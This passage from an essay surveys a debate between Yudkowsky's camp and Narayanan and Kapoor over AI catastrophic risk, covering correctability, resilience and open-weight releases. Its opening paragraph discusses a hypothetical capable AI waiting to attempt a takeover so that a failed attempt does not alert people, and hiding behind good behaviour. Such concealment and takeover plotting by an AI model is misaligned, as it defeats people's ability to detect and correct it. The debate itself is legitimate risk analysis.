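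Others in the discussion reply that a capable system would have reason to wait, because a failed early attempt would alert everyone. Good behaviour in less capable systems may therefore be weak evidence. But one of them, who broadly sides with the book, allows that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected stronger rivals soon, and that its attempt would give people a warning.

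The sides also disagree about how far lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky calls this a quantitative question that his examples can't settle. That seems right, since the Mars Observer shows that careful testing can miss a fatal fault, but other probes reached Mars. Evidence on AI is also hard to interpret. A commenter on the book proposes that developers first reduce lying and similar failures in today's models to nearly zero, while another warns that falling failure rates can look like progress when they aren't.

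The record of past pollutants can't settle whether AI failures can be corrected, because people can study that record only if their civilisation survived every pollutant in it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor on similar grounds, arguing that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

Opinions also differ on whether people will build defences in time. In a slide from his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks with "we have work to do but we're on track". In their 2026 essay, however, Kapoor and Narayanan call government efforts to build resilience underwhelming and say the United States has yet to take concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support.

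Residence time matters most for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them because defenders can use them and no single company then controls the technology. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. But changing the policy would not recall models already released. They argue that holding models back would still gain little, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Those months only postpone the same attacks unless hospitals and power companies use them to fix their systems.
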